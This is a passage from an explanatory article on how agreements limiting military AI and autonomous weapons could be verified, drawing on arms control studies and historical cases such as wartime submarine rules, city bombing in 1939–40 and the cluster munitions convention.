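National weapons reviews are the closest thing to inspection that these promises require. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Turkey and the United States are not parties, although the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

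The reviewers can see far more than any foreign inspector. For a target-recognition system, military lawyers and engineers could ask how often it confuses ambulances with army lorries, in what weather the developers tested it, and whether it will work in a city as well as a desert. They could then limit approval to open country. But the reviewers work for the state that wants the weapon, and the treaty does not require that state to publish their findings or confirm that a review took place. Outsiders may know that a review procedure exists, but they will rarely learn whether it has ever led the state to reject a weapon.

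The December draft would encourage states to share their experience of such reviews voluntarily, subject to military and commercial secrecy. This could help a government that wants to improve its reviews, but it could not prove anything to a rival.

### How unusual this is

Many arms control agreements provide for no more verification than these rules do. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can verify compliance. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only consult one another about concerns. The fourth level, with no oversight, is the largest group and contains about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 per cent.

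The figure counts agreements rather than weapons, although a heading in the study refers to "40% of all regulated weapons". A small regional deal therefore counts as much as the worldwide ban on chemical weapons. The study also applies its top category more loosely than the definition suggests. Wan, Tefera and colleagues list the American-Soviet SALT, INF and START agreements among the successes of independent inspection, although the two governments did the checking themselves, using their own satellites for SALT and inspecting each other under INF and START. The general finding is still plausible, as is the decline the study describes, from 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s to none in the following decade.

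*Trust but Quantify*, a companion analysis by Wan, Miars and colleagues, examines whether more dangerous weapons get stricter checks. It scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features, including the number of checks, how much inspectors can see and whether inspections happen automatically. The first two counted most. START I scored highest, at 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but the analysis found that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. Washington and Moscow could demand strict checks because they stood to gain equally from them.

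Both analyses came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and the scores depend heavily on the chosen features and weights. The Antarctic Treaty scores only 17, although it lets its main members inspect any station on the continent at any time. An agreement with a low score can also succeed. Lamberth and Scharre count the treaty against nuclear weapons on the seabed among the successful early bans, even though it scores 14.

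### Why a state might keep an unverified promise

Lamberth and Scharre argue that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether states keep it. Reciprocity, the fear that an enemy will respond in kind, matters more. An agreement helps by specifying what both sides should refrain from. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other, and concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

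Some promises also serve the state that makes them. Neither the United States nor China benefits if a software error starts a nuclear war, so each has a reason to keep humans in control whatever the other does. Professional officers have a similar reason to test a target recogniser, because one that attacks ambulances may also attack their own troops. An army that treats lawful conduct as part of its job may hold itself to stricter limits than an enemy could force on it. Lamberth and Scharre add that domestic institutions can make democracies slower to abandon a treaty after an opponent has broken it.

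Reputation can matter even to states that refuse to sign a treaty. In 2007, governments frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva began separate talks on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs. They set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, and Wan, Tefera and colleagues say it has made using these weapons more damaging to a country's reputation. They recommend the same approach for autonomous weapons. This approach would avoid the Russian veto but probably produce a treaty without Russia, the United States or China.

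Confidence-building measures make each side's conduct easier to predict without proving that it complies with a limit. Lamberth and Scharre recommend regular talks with allies and competitors about how militaries may use AI. An older example is the 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on how their ships should behave when they met at sea. It needed no inspectors, because each captain could see what the other ship did. Navies could similarly agree on how far uncrewed ships must stay from crewed ones, without examining each other's software.

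### Rules for those who would comply anyway

Sceptics reply that states sign such rules only when they give up nothing by doing so. A promise to test weapons changes little for a careful army that already tests them, and an army that wants to cheat can sign the promise and ignore it. Lamberth and Scharre partly concede this, observing that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable. This helps explain why states have banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones.

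Past agreements without international inspectors support some of each argument.

| Rule | Could the other side see a breach? | Did states want the weapon or tactic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on warships on the Great Lakes, 1817 | Yes | Not much, once the war was over | Largely kept |
| Submarines must warn merchant ships, First World War | Yes | Yes | Germany tried to comply, then stopped |
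| No bombing of cities, Britain and Germany, 1939–40 | Yes | Yes | Held until August 1940 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Hardly | The Soviet Union did | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Probably, from injuries | Not much | Kept so far |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | Many non-members did | Russia and Ukraine, both non-members, have used them |

The sceptics are right about most of these cases. The ban on blinding lasers worked, but no army had come to depend on them, whereas armies already use thousands of drones with target recognition. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and secretly broke it. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025 because it feared a Russian attack, which suggests that even a state that joined willingly may withdraw when a weapon starts to look useful.

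City bombing is the best evidence against them. Britain and Germany both had bombers and a reason to use them, and no inspector was watching. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held back at first because he feared British retaliation. The restraint ended after German aircraft strayed off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Germany then began the Blitz. The unverified rule had restrained two enemies at war, but an accident ended it. A software fault that sends a drone into a hospital could end a similar agreement just as quickly, because the victims could not tell whether the strike was ordered.

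Fear of retaliation also depends on each side noticing what the other does. Residents know when their city has been bombed, but soldiers hit by a drone usually can't tell whether a pilot or software chose them. An army that has promised to keep humans in control may therefore suspect that its enemy has already stopped doing so. This makes reciprocity weakest for the human-control rule that most states in Geneva want. Reciprocity should work better for a rule against sending any armed drones into cities, because the other side could see a violation.

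The submarine rule is probably the closest parallel to a requirement for human control. It required captains to surface, give a warning and take the crew on board before sinking a merchant ship. Surfacing exposed the submarine to gunfire, even from lightly armed merchant ships, and Germany stopped trying to comply. A drone that has to wait for a human command is similarly vulnerable, because the enemy can stop it by jamming the link.
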